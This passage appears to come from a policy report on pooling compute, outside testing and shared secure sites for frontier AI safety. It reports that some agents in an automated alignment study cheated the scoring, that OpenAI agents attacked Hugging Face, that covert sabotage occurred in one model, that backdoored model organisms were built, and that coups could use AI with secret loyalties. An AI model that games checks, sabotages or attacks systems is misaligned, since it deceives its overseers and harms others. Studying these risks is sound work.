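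Outside testing mainly provides shared safety knowledge, and it also saves some resources, because one institute can build a difficult biology or hacking test and use it on every company's models. It may reduce racing a little if all the leading developers face the same tests before release, but a voluntary review of up to 30 days slows only the companies that take part. It doesn't lengthen anyone's lead, and it slightly increases the risk of theft because more people and computer systems handle unreleased models. It could produce a binding decision to stop only if the law made release depend on the results. Even then, the decision would block only the model's release. The company could continue training the model and using it internally, and OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they attacked Hugging Face.

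## Pooling computing power for safety work

Outside testers examine models that someone else has trained, usually on the developer's own machines. Researchers who want to retrain a large model or study what happens inside it need chips, and few universities can afford enough of them. Governments have begun to buy chips and share them out, and some companies have promised part of their own stock to safety work. "Public compute" can mean any of three things:

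- Compute for outside researchers gives universities, small companies and public bodies time on a shared machine for all kinds of projects.
- Reserved safety compute sets time aside for safety work, either on a public machine or inside a company.
- Compute for a rival model helps a country or a group of companies train advanced models of their own.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, serves university scientists, AISI and companies that the government has chosen to support. Sovereign AI, the government unit that picks those companies, includes next-generation models among its focus areas. A sponsor therefore needs to check who gets the computing time, because a scheme's name gives little clue.

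### How public compute can add a racer

In the five-team race model, a subsidised sixth team lowers everyone's safety level from 0.40 to 0.33, as much as a thief does. A seventh lowers it to 0.29, a captured share of about −19 per cent. A government that pays for a new frontier developer may therefore undo some of the benefit of its safety institute.

These figures assume that the newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the strongest. A project that starts years behind would put little pressure on the leaders, so the danger grows only if the subsidy makes the project competitive. Jensen and colleagues' model of industrial policy suggests that a partly successful subsidy is the worst outcome, because making one developer only somewhat more productive can reduce safety.

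There are still good reasons to want a rival model. A country with its own frontier developer would be less exposed to decisions like the US government's over British testing. Having more developers also makes it harder for one project to gain overwhelming power. The people running a publicly owned project might care less about winning, which is part of the appeal of proposals for a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva.

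A sponsor can limit the damage through the contract. It could require anyone who trains a model above a certain size on public chips to admit outside evaluators and pass agreed tests before release. Private developers can refuse such terms, but a company that depends on subsidised chips has a strong reason to accept them.

### The main schemes in late 2026

The American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR shares computing resources among applicants, mostly time on existing government supercomputers, plus cloud time and software donated by companies. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF.

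*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's CSET, estimated that NAIRR's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta and Microsoft had each bought over 150,000 H100s by then. Summit, a supercomputer due to close in October 2024, supplied 87.5 per cent of NAIRR's total, so the remaining machines were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. NAIRR has added other systems since, but nobody appears to have published a newer total.

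Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. The money pays for a national portal, user support and coordination rather than a large new machine. In 2023 the government's task force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

Safety is one of NAIRR's several purposes. The NSF lists "AI interpretability, security and trust" as the last of its four goals for NAIRR, and Columbia University's guide for applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, puts AI safety alongside cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. Neither source mentions a share of resources reserved for safety. OpenAI, though, offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic offered ten researchers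 working on climate change access to Claude.

Britain's main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A second machine, Zenith, is at Cambridge. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promises over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. One AI exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second at the lower precision that AI models can use.

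Users get computing time instead of money, measured in chip hours (one chip for one hour). First-time users can have up to 10,000 chip hours over three months. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and a partial lottery chose among the strong ones. The priority areas were fusion, medical research, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Safety researchers would have had to fit their work under AI for scientific discovery, for example as a new algorithm. The government can pause any project's access when it needs the machine for something urgent.

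AISI doesn't have to compete for this time because the Roadmap guarantees it a dedicated track for testing models and studying frontier risks, and lets it decide how to use the track. This is the clearest case of a government reserving compute for safety. It continues a 2023 promise to give AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to the first machines. The government does not appear to have published the track's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it grows as the machines do.

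Britain also helps safety researchers outside government. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Only alignment researchers can use the credits.

The European Union has 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them, and 13 smaller branches. They offer free, customised support to start-ups and small companies, according to *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers.

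The planned gigafactories would be much bigger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU wants up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. The tender rules require each to have three to four times as many chips as the largest AI Factory, which implies that the largest has about 25,000. The headline budget is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Companies would pay for most of the rest.

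Bids for one group of sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the other group to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets. Construction was supposed to start in 2027.

The gigafactories are the clearest case of compute for a rival model. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) says they will give companies, universities and public authorities infrastructure for training and adapting advanced frontier models. The official summary of the tender mentions sovereignty and competitiveness but no share for safety research. Because the public money will take the form of a guarantee to buy computing time, governments could still decide in advance to give part of that time to safety researchers.

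California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act set up a consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The Act aims for AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, but it provides no chips or budget and sets no fixed share for safety work. The people who draft the access rules could still set one, which would be much easier before the cluster has users.

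### How far the chips go

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can draw up to about a kilowatt. Adding 50% for cooling, storage and networking brings the whole machine to about 8 megawatts, so Colossus 2 has about 115 times as much power. The gap in computing power is wider, because its newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity.

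On this measure, one per cent of Colossus 2 would be bigger than Isambard-AI. Britain's twentyfold expansion would reach about a sixth of Colossus 2's present size by 2030. If Europe builds all seven gigafactories at the minimum size, together they will have 600,000 chips and need about 900 megawatts, roughly as much as Colossus 2, a single private site, already has.

Researchers don't need to match a company's data centre, though. A better test is how many of them an allocation could keep busy. One common kind of safety experiment uses a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault, such as writing insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. They then check whether detection methods can find the fault. With a large open model that needs many chips to run, one such experiment might take:

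1. Ten training runs, half with the hidden fault and half without, each on 64 chips for a day. That comes to 15,360 chip hours.
2. Tests of the detection methods on all ten versions, each on 16 chips for 60 hours, or another 9,600.
3. The same again for failed runs and repeats, which brings the total to about 50,000.

The sizes are assumptions, but 50,000 chip hours is the smallest award in Britain's open call. A researcher who ran four 50,000-hour experiments a year would need 200,000 chip hours. The table assumes that cloud companies charge £2.50 or €2.50 per chip hour, that machines do useful work 80 per cent of the time, and that Colossus 2 has as many Isambard-type chips as its power could run.

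| Allocation | Chip hours | Experiments | Researchers supported for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time user's award on the British machines | 10,000 | One fifth | None |
| Alignment Project's cloud credits | 2 million | 40 | 10 |
| Britain's 2026 open call | 8 million | 160 | 40 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 38 million | 760 | 190 |
| 5% of the gigafactory time that €2 billion would buy | 40 million | 800 | 200 |
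| Colossus 2 for a year | 4.4 billion | 88,000 | 22,000 |

Colossus 2 could do all the computing covered by Britain's open call in about 16 hours. But the table also shows that even small reservations would provide useful capacity. Five per cent of the time that governments are already likely to buy in the gigafactories would support about 200 researchers, more than the whole of Isambard-AI could. If five large developers each gave one per cent of a site like Colossus 2, the shared pool would be nearly six times the size of Isambard-AI.

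The same experiment on a model small enough to fit on one chip might need only 1,000 chip hours, and a first-time user's award would cover ten such experiments. A shortage of compute therefore doesn't hold back research on small models.

Pretraining experiments are at the other extreme. Testing whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data permanently removes a dangerous ability means training a model from scratch, probably more than once. CSET calculated that all the computing time NAIRR had allocated in 2024 could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once but could not have trained GPT-4. Public compute helps most with experiments between these extremes, which adapt or examine existing large models.

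### Chips don't come with a model

Researchers with plenty of chips still need a model to run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the use of their best models but keep the weights private. Credits such as those OpenAI gave to NAIRR let outsiders query the models, but not retrain them, look inside them or examine versions that the company hasn't released. Extra public compute would therefore not have helped an outsider catch OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face.

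Open models fill part of the gap. How far they trail the frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, but in October 2026 the best downloadable models still scored far below the leader on Artificial Analysis's combined index.

A delay of some months matters little for developing methods. Researchers can train hidden faults into open models, try to strip out their safeguards, and test monitors on them. They can also study how the models process information. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses NAIRR resources, helps American researchers do this with large models. Sharing the models also saves compute, because teams don't each have to load a copy that fills 16 chips. The NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes another project, in which researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette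 found that attackers could manipulate coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal.

Open models are much less useful for finding flaws in a particular company's model. Lynch and colleagues saw almost all the covert sabotage in a single model, so finding no problem in an open model is weak evidence that a closed one has none. Open models cannot help spot a dangerous ability that first appears at the frontier, because closed models will have had it for months by the time an open one does.

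The obvious remedy is to provide model access along with the compute. A developer could agree to take code from researchers who hold a public award, run it on one of its unreleased models, check the output for trade secrets, and return the results. The researchers would never handle the weights, so the risk of theft would hardly rise. The arrangement would take staff time and give the developer less control over what outsiders learn, so developers are unlikely to offer it widely unless a government makes it a condition of something they want, such as public contracts.

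### When AI systems do the research

Compute would become much more important if AI systems did most of the safety research, because buying more chips would then also add researchers. Anthropic tried this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how people could train an AI system more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human supervisors and labels the training examples, making mistakes. A larger model learns from those labels, and the researchers look for training methods that help it outperform the small model.

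The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers, from 0 if the larger model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers spent a week tuning the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents each worked in an isolated environment, shared findings on a common forum, and could submit methods to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 after about 800 combined hours of work over five days. This cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per hour of agent work.

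At that price, the Alignment Project's whole fund of about $36 million would buy some 1.6 million agent hours, or 800 years of full-time work. That figure takes the result at face value, and there are several reasons not to:

- Anthropic chose a problem with a score that a computer could calculate. Most alignment problems have no such score, and people would have to judge the results.
- The best method worked well on mathematics problems that the agents had not seen, but only about half as well on programming.
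- When Anthropic tried the approach in its real training system with Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.
- Some agents cheated. One worked out that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the weak teacher, and another ran pieces of code to find the correct answers.

If AI agents doing safety research produce thousands of results, and cheating makes some of them subtly wrong, people who can check the work become scarcer than chips. A programme that reserved compute for automated research would also have to pay for those people.

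Compute might not be the bottleneck even if the agents worked well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using about a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so a laboratory with many AI researchers could manage with few chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were not substitutes, and adding researchers without adding chips achieved little. Data from four companies isn't enough to settle which version is right.

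If the second version is right, whoever allocates the chips will largely decide how much safety research gets done, and a developer under competitive pressure will want to use them for capabilities. Compute reserved for safety work would then be among the most valuable things an arrangement could secure. If the first version is right, reserved compute would matter less but would still help with experiments on large models.

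### Whether a reservation holds

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known reservation of compute for safety work so far, promising 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by that date to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

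That summer Altman restated the promise as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The original promise was for research on a single long-term problem, while company-wide safety efforts could include filters on ChatGPT and other work that OpenAI needed for its products anyway. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept either promise.

Under the original wording, the reserved share of OpenAI's computing power could have shrunk even if the company had kept its promise. If a company promised a fifth of its chips when it had 100, and had 500 two years later, the 20 reserved chips would be 4 per cent of its total.

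The evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver the promised compute comes from a former leader of the safety team and from anonymous sources, and one failure doesn't prove that every reservation will fail. But it does show that the next one should reserve a share of the company's current compute, exclude ordinary product testing from its definition of safety work, and let the safety team book chips without asking the managers who run the next big training run. The software that schedules work on a cluster normally records which project used which chips and for how long, so an embedded evaluator could check a compute pledge more easily than most promises about safety. Someone would still have to check that projects labelled as safety work really were safety work.

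Reserving computing power for safety work could be worthwhile. In Gan's model, a compulsory safety share produced about 30 per cent of the benefit of a merger, but only because it covered every laboratory and slowed them all. A company that reserved chips on its own would fall behind. If the companies agreed to move a fifth of their chips away from capabilities, the agreement could look like a joint limit on output under competition law, so a government would probably have to impose the rule.

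Of the six benefits of a merger, pooled compute mainly provides more resources for safety work. Public schemes have provided little so far because few of them reserve any computing time for safety. Pooled compute also spreads some safety knowledge when users publish their results. Giving compute to outside researchers does almost nothing to slow the race between developers, while using it to build a rival model could speed up the race and would create another set of weights to steal. Only a rule requiring every frontier developer to reserve compute for safety would slow the race noticeably. None of the designs gives the leading developer a longer lead that it could use to be more cautious. None lets anyone stop the industry either, although a government that owns a supercomputer can refuse to let a dangerous training run use it.

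## Building one high-security research site

Public computing schemes give safety researchers chips, but rarely unreleased models or a safe place to keep them. One high-security research site could provide all three. Many proposals call such a site a "CERN for AI", but people use the name for anything from a shared test centre to a world monopoly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage warns that different design choices may lead to very different outcomes, and he isn't sure he wants to keep using the term.

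A designer has to settle six things:

1. What work the site does
2. Who may enter
3. Whose models it holds
4. How strong an attacker it must keep out
5. What may leave the building
6. Whether members may still train frontier models elsewhere

The site's effect on safety depends mostly on whether members may train models elsewhere. The other choices mainly affect how useful, secure and affordable it is.

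### The work, the staff and the models

A site that does only safety research and testing is the least ambitious design. Researchers from rival companies would share chips and secure rooms, study models that misbehave, and then return to employers that train their own models. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that a shared centre could arrange access to leading models, so that researchers could compare the models' safety and robustness in a way no single laboratory can.

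In *A Joint International AI Lab* (2025), Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose a laboratory that several governments would run together. They use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists in sealed suits handle viruses such as Ebola, as a precedent for the new laboratory's operating rules and decision-making. They also consider how to protect research secrets and how the laboratory should respond if its work reveals a threat to global security.

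The comparison with biology supports strict containment but not a single site, because dozens of maximum-containment laboratories operate around the world. Smallpox is a closer precedent. After the disease was eradicated, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and since the 1980s only two, one American and one Russian, have officially held the live virus. The other laboratories lost little by giving it up because smallpox has almost no commercial value. AI developers would lose much more by giving up their frontier models, which earn them billions.

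Other proposals would have the site build advanced models. *CERN for AI*, a plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues published by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a European laboratory with three to ten research programmes on neglected routes to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Juijn and colleagues don't think Europe can beat American companies by using the same methods. The laboratory would still train large models, partly for the experience and partly to make money.

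Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in their memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle powers pool chips, researchers and data to build models that compete with the best. Their main motive is independence. They estimate that the US has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 and the EU 5, and they fear that everyone else will have to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind.

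Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, give a different reason for building the best models in one place. A country that falls behind in a race for decisive military power may attack before the leader wins. Disarmament is unattractive because the same models that help armies also cure diseases and create wealth. Since copying a model costs almost nothing, the leader could end the race by sharing its model with the other country. However, either country could share a weaker model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory so well funded that neither country could secretly build a better model. They suggest merging two leading companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek.

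Even with a joint laboratory, each government could suspect the other of secretly being ahead, because a country that can hide a better model can also hide a better laboratory. The proposal works only if both governments put most of their chips and talent into the joint laboratory and each can check that the other has done so.

Each plan also needs staff who pass security checks. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months, and normally only citizens can hold one. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, so a site that admitted only Americans would exclude many of the best. An international site would need its own vetting system that every member trusted.

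Companies that brought their models to a shared site would also worry about leaks to the other companies there. Guards can monitor the large files that hold model weights, but algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Goldstein and Salib would welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers because they want both sides to advance together. Competing companies would not, and antitrust lawyers would also object to rival firms' staff sharing plans. A site for companies therefore needs separate, locked working areas, which reduce the exchange of ideas that a merger would bring.

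### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for rating the protection of model weights comes from the research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier companies, and sorted attackers into classes by their skill, time and money. A site reaches a given security level (SL) if it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

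| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
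| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights. A site could reach SL5 and still have its algorithmic insights stolen or a training run sabotaged. RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum, so an SL3 site may stop some state operations but not others.

No frontier company has reached SL5, the top of the scale. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a leader of the task force writing the rules for SL5 said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming rarer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This is one of the strongest arguments for a site that governments run or protect.

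*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to specify how to build a site that meets the top security level, SL5. It sets out 43 controls and aims for the first SL5 sites in 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. The *Security Architecture* section borrows construction rules from the secure rooms in which American officials read intelligence, including shielding against signals that leak from equipment. It also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the model weights, so that a thief who defeated every other defence still couldn't get the weights out quickly.

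A limit on outgoing data would make a model's weights slow to steal. If the weights fill two terabytes and the site can send out one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 2,000 days, or 500 if the thief compressed them to a quarter of their size. One gigabyte holds about 190 million words of text, enough for 3,000 researchers to each take out 60,000 words a day. A public chatbot that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million users would need more than 500 times as much, so a limit this low is workable for a research site but not for one that also sells its models to the public.

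High security also requires more staff and money and slows work down, and nobody appears to have published a reliable total cost for an SL5 site. As a rough guide, Juijn and colleagues estimate that their proposed European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their itemised budget totals €31.5 billion, including €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. It does not list security separately. If secure construction raised the cost of the buildings by half, and the site hired another 1,000 guards, vetting officers and security engineers at €150,000 a year each, the total would rise by about 12 per cent.

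The loss of speed is probably more serious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that ordinary monitoring may not be able to handle the amount of data moving around an AI data centre, and that shutting down to contain an attack wastes computing time. On the European budget, each day of shutdown would waste nearly €29 million.

Strict rules may also prevent a project from training one model at several sites. The standard's *Open Questions* include whether anyone can secure the fast connections this requires. If not, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on disks, which could make such training impractical. Juijn and colleagues want up to five campuses with fast links between them, and Forethought's international project would spread its data centres across member countries. Either project might have to choose between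 top security and training across its sites.

These delays are in effect part of the safety tax, and a developer that accepts them alone can lose its lead. Suppose a company would take nine months to make progress that takes its nearest rival 12. If security cut its speed by a quarter, it would also take 12 months and lose its three-month lead. A site that every leading developer had to use would slow them all equally, which a voluntary site can't do.

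### When a shared site reduces the targets

A shared site leaves thieves fewer targets only if the companies using it stop keeping copies of the same models elsewhere. For example, if each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to theft in a given year, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 41 per cent. Moving the models to a shared site with a 2 per cent chance of theft would lower the total to 2 per cent if the companies kept no other copies, but raise it to about 42 per cent if they did.

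| Arrangement | Places that hold top models | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, no shared site | 5 | 41% |
| Five companies send copies to a shared site | 6 | 42% |
| Three of the five move in and keep no copies outside | 3 | 21% |
| All five move in and keep no copies outside | 1 | 2% |

The result depends on the shared site being much safer. If its yearly chance of a theft were also 10 per cent, moving all five models there would still cut the chance of losing at least one from 41 to 10 per cent, but a successful thief would get all five. The average number of models stolen would stay at half a model a year. A site that held every leading model would also attract more determined attackers than any one company does now.

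Even the bottom row of the table applies only to models that companies haven't released. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online, and serving millions of customers takes copies in many data centres. A shared site could protect a model while researchers train and test it, but it would lose much of that advantage once the model was released, so it helps most with models that are too dangerous to sell.

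Some designs deliberately send model weights off the site. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would make one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and each government would have to protect its own copy. Theft between the two countries would be less of a concern because each would already have a version, but criminals and other states would have two places to attack. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally. If the split covered all their AI chips, the United States would have to hand over about 40 per cent of its own, on Abecassis and colleagues' figures. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that.

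### Whether members may train elsewhere

The proposals differ most in what happens to everyone else's frontier training.

| Proposal | Members | Main work | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | EU countries, perhaps others later | Research on trustworthy AI, and large models | Continues |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Frontier models | Continues |
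| Goldstein and Salib | United States and China | The world's best models | Continues, with less government money |
| Pre-Training Project | Western countries | Pretraining and safety testing | Only the later stages continue |
| Forethought | Nine founding countries, open to others | AGI | Members ban it |

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier CIGI paper, divides AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence. Countries would allow very high-risk AI only inside a joint laboratory, and would prohibit extremely risky AI until adequate safety measures existed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a proposal from the London AI company Conjecture, goes furthest and amounts to a full merger. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a global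 moratorium on everyone else.

The five-team race model makes the difference easy to see.

- A site that hosts only safety research leaves five teams racing, so its captured share is zero unless its research makes safety cheaper.
- A site that builds its own competitive model adds a sixth team, so its captured share is negative.
- A site that replaces two of the five teams leaves four, and captures one sixth of the benefit.
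- A site that every team must use for frontier training leaves one team, and captures all of it.

Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would be the third of these if it merged one American and one Chinese company and left the other three alone. Its main potential benefit is that each country would mind less if the other succeeded. In the model, safety would be complete if the laboratory halved enmity among the four remaining teams. But three of those teams would be private companies with commercial reasons to race, and a treaty between governments might not change how much they mind losing.

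A ban on frontier training outside the site has to define frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would define it by the amount of computing used, and inspectors would track AI chips and monitor their use. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year, so after two years, an outsider could stay under a fixed limit and train a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, which is much harder to police than chips. Its drafters believe that it would work technically if countries adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist.

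Control of the chips could make a ban easier to enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in one joint project. Countries without certified rules for frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips.

### Centralising one stage of training

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project for pretraining, intended to get much of the benefit of a ban with less concentration of power. The Pre-Training Project would train the large base models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. Only the project could increase the computing used for pretraining, so Western companies would stop racing at that stage. The project couldn't sell services or charge monopoly prices, and outsiders would watch it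 closely.

Dividing the work this way would also save the cost of pretraining several flagship models. Every company that received a copy of the weights would become another target, but companies could instead adapt the model through a controlled connection to the site.

The weak point is the boundary between stages, because developers now get many of their improvements from reinforcement learning after pretraining. If companies could do as much of this as they liked, the race would move to that stage. A company's training might also bring out a dangerous ability that the central project's tests had missed in the base model. To prevent both, the project would have to control large reinforcement-learning runs and test the finished models, which would make it close to a merger. Hadshar and Davidson's larger doubt also applies, because a project with the best AI in the West might not keep to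 a rule against using it.

### Control of a compulsory site

Forethought proposes dividing control among governments to guard against concentrated power. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

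The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would hold 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing weights or changing the model's basic goals would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

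The requirement that six founders agree is a stronger protection than the two-thirds threshold. Companies that bought shares would get no vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then reach two thirds by itself, but would still have to persuade five other founders.

Forethought also proposes two physical safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders. Forethought adds the caveat "if technically feasible", which matters because a model has to be unlocked to run. A government that seized a working data centre might therefore be able to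 keep using the model there. The kill switches would then be the last defence, but if any of nine governments could use them, hackers could shut the project down by breaching any one government's access.

These safeguards would make abuse harder than in a purely American project, but they wouldn't remove the danger. Most of them depend on the United States letting other countries restrain it after it has gained an enormous advantage.

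### Objections and replies

Critics of a joint research centre argue that AI safety lacks enforcement more than research, so a centre that can't compel anyone would leave companies as eager to race as before. They would prefer governments to agree on limits, then set up an agency to verify them. The race model supports their point about incentives. Supporters can reply that a centre could offer companies benefits, such as protection against foreign spies, on condition that they accept its rules. The centre would also train the staff and build the secure rooms that an inspection agency would later need.

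## How the ranking changes with the danger feared

If every frontier developer had to train its models at one secure site, a reckless company would have nowhere else to go, but whoever ran the site would have power over the whole industry. Which of these matters more depends on the disaster a designer most wants to prevent.

### Three dangers

In a fast takeover, a misaligned AI system gains control within days or months, before people can organise a response. A single failure at one developer could be enough to cause such a takeover.

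People could gradually and permanently lose control of their societies even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will struggle to compete with companies that don't. Wages will fall, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters.

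In a power seizure, a small group uses AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Until now, a coup has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that armies or ministries later install, or a few insiders could keep the AI systems with the strongest hacking, planning and weapons-design abilities for themselves.

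### The arrangements against the six benefits

The table compares each arrangement with a full merger. The marks are judgements about the arrangements as they stood, or as their sponsors planned them, in late 2026. Developers at the required site keep separate teams and models. If the site trained the world's only frontier model, it would effectively be a merger.

| Arrangement | Less racing | Longer lead | Fewer targets | Shared knowledge | More safety resources | Binding stop |
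|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and common standards | None: no limit on pace | None: rivals gain equally | None: same copies | Partial: members only | None yet: no shared auditors | None: voluntary |
| Joint safety research | Partial: can make safety cheaper | None: rivals gain equally | None: same copies | Partial: few unreleased models | Partial: small funds | None: no authority |
| Outside testing | None: short, voluntary reviews | None: rivals stay as close | None: more people handle models | Partial: few detailed results | Partial: one test, many models | None: can't block a release |
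| Compute for safety research | None: developers keep their pace | None: rivals stay as close | None: same copies | Partial: users publish | Partial: little reserved time | None: covers public machines only |
| Optional secure site | None: training continues outside | None: rivals stay as close | Partial: if no copies stay outside | Partial: locked work areas | Partial: shared guards and buildings | None: members can leave |
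| Required secure site | Partial: common rules, rival teams | None: rivals work side by side | Partial: released models leave | Partial: locked work areas | Partial: shared guards and buildings | Full: one authority can close it |

### Weighing the benefits

The next table scores each benefit against each danger, with one point for each per cent of the danger removed. These scores are also judgements, and readers can substitute their own. The points for a fast takeover add up to 100 because they are based on the race model's assumption that a merger is completely safe, so each score in that column is also a captured share. A minus sign means the supposed benefit makes the danger worse.

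| Benefit | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Power seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less racing | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Longer lead | 15 | 0 | −60 |
| Fewer targets | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared knowledge | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| More safety resources | 10 | 0 | 5 |
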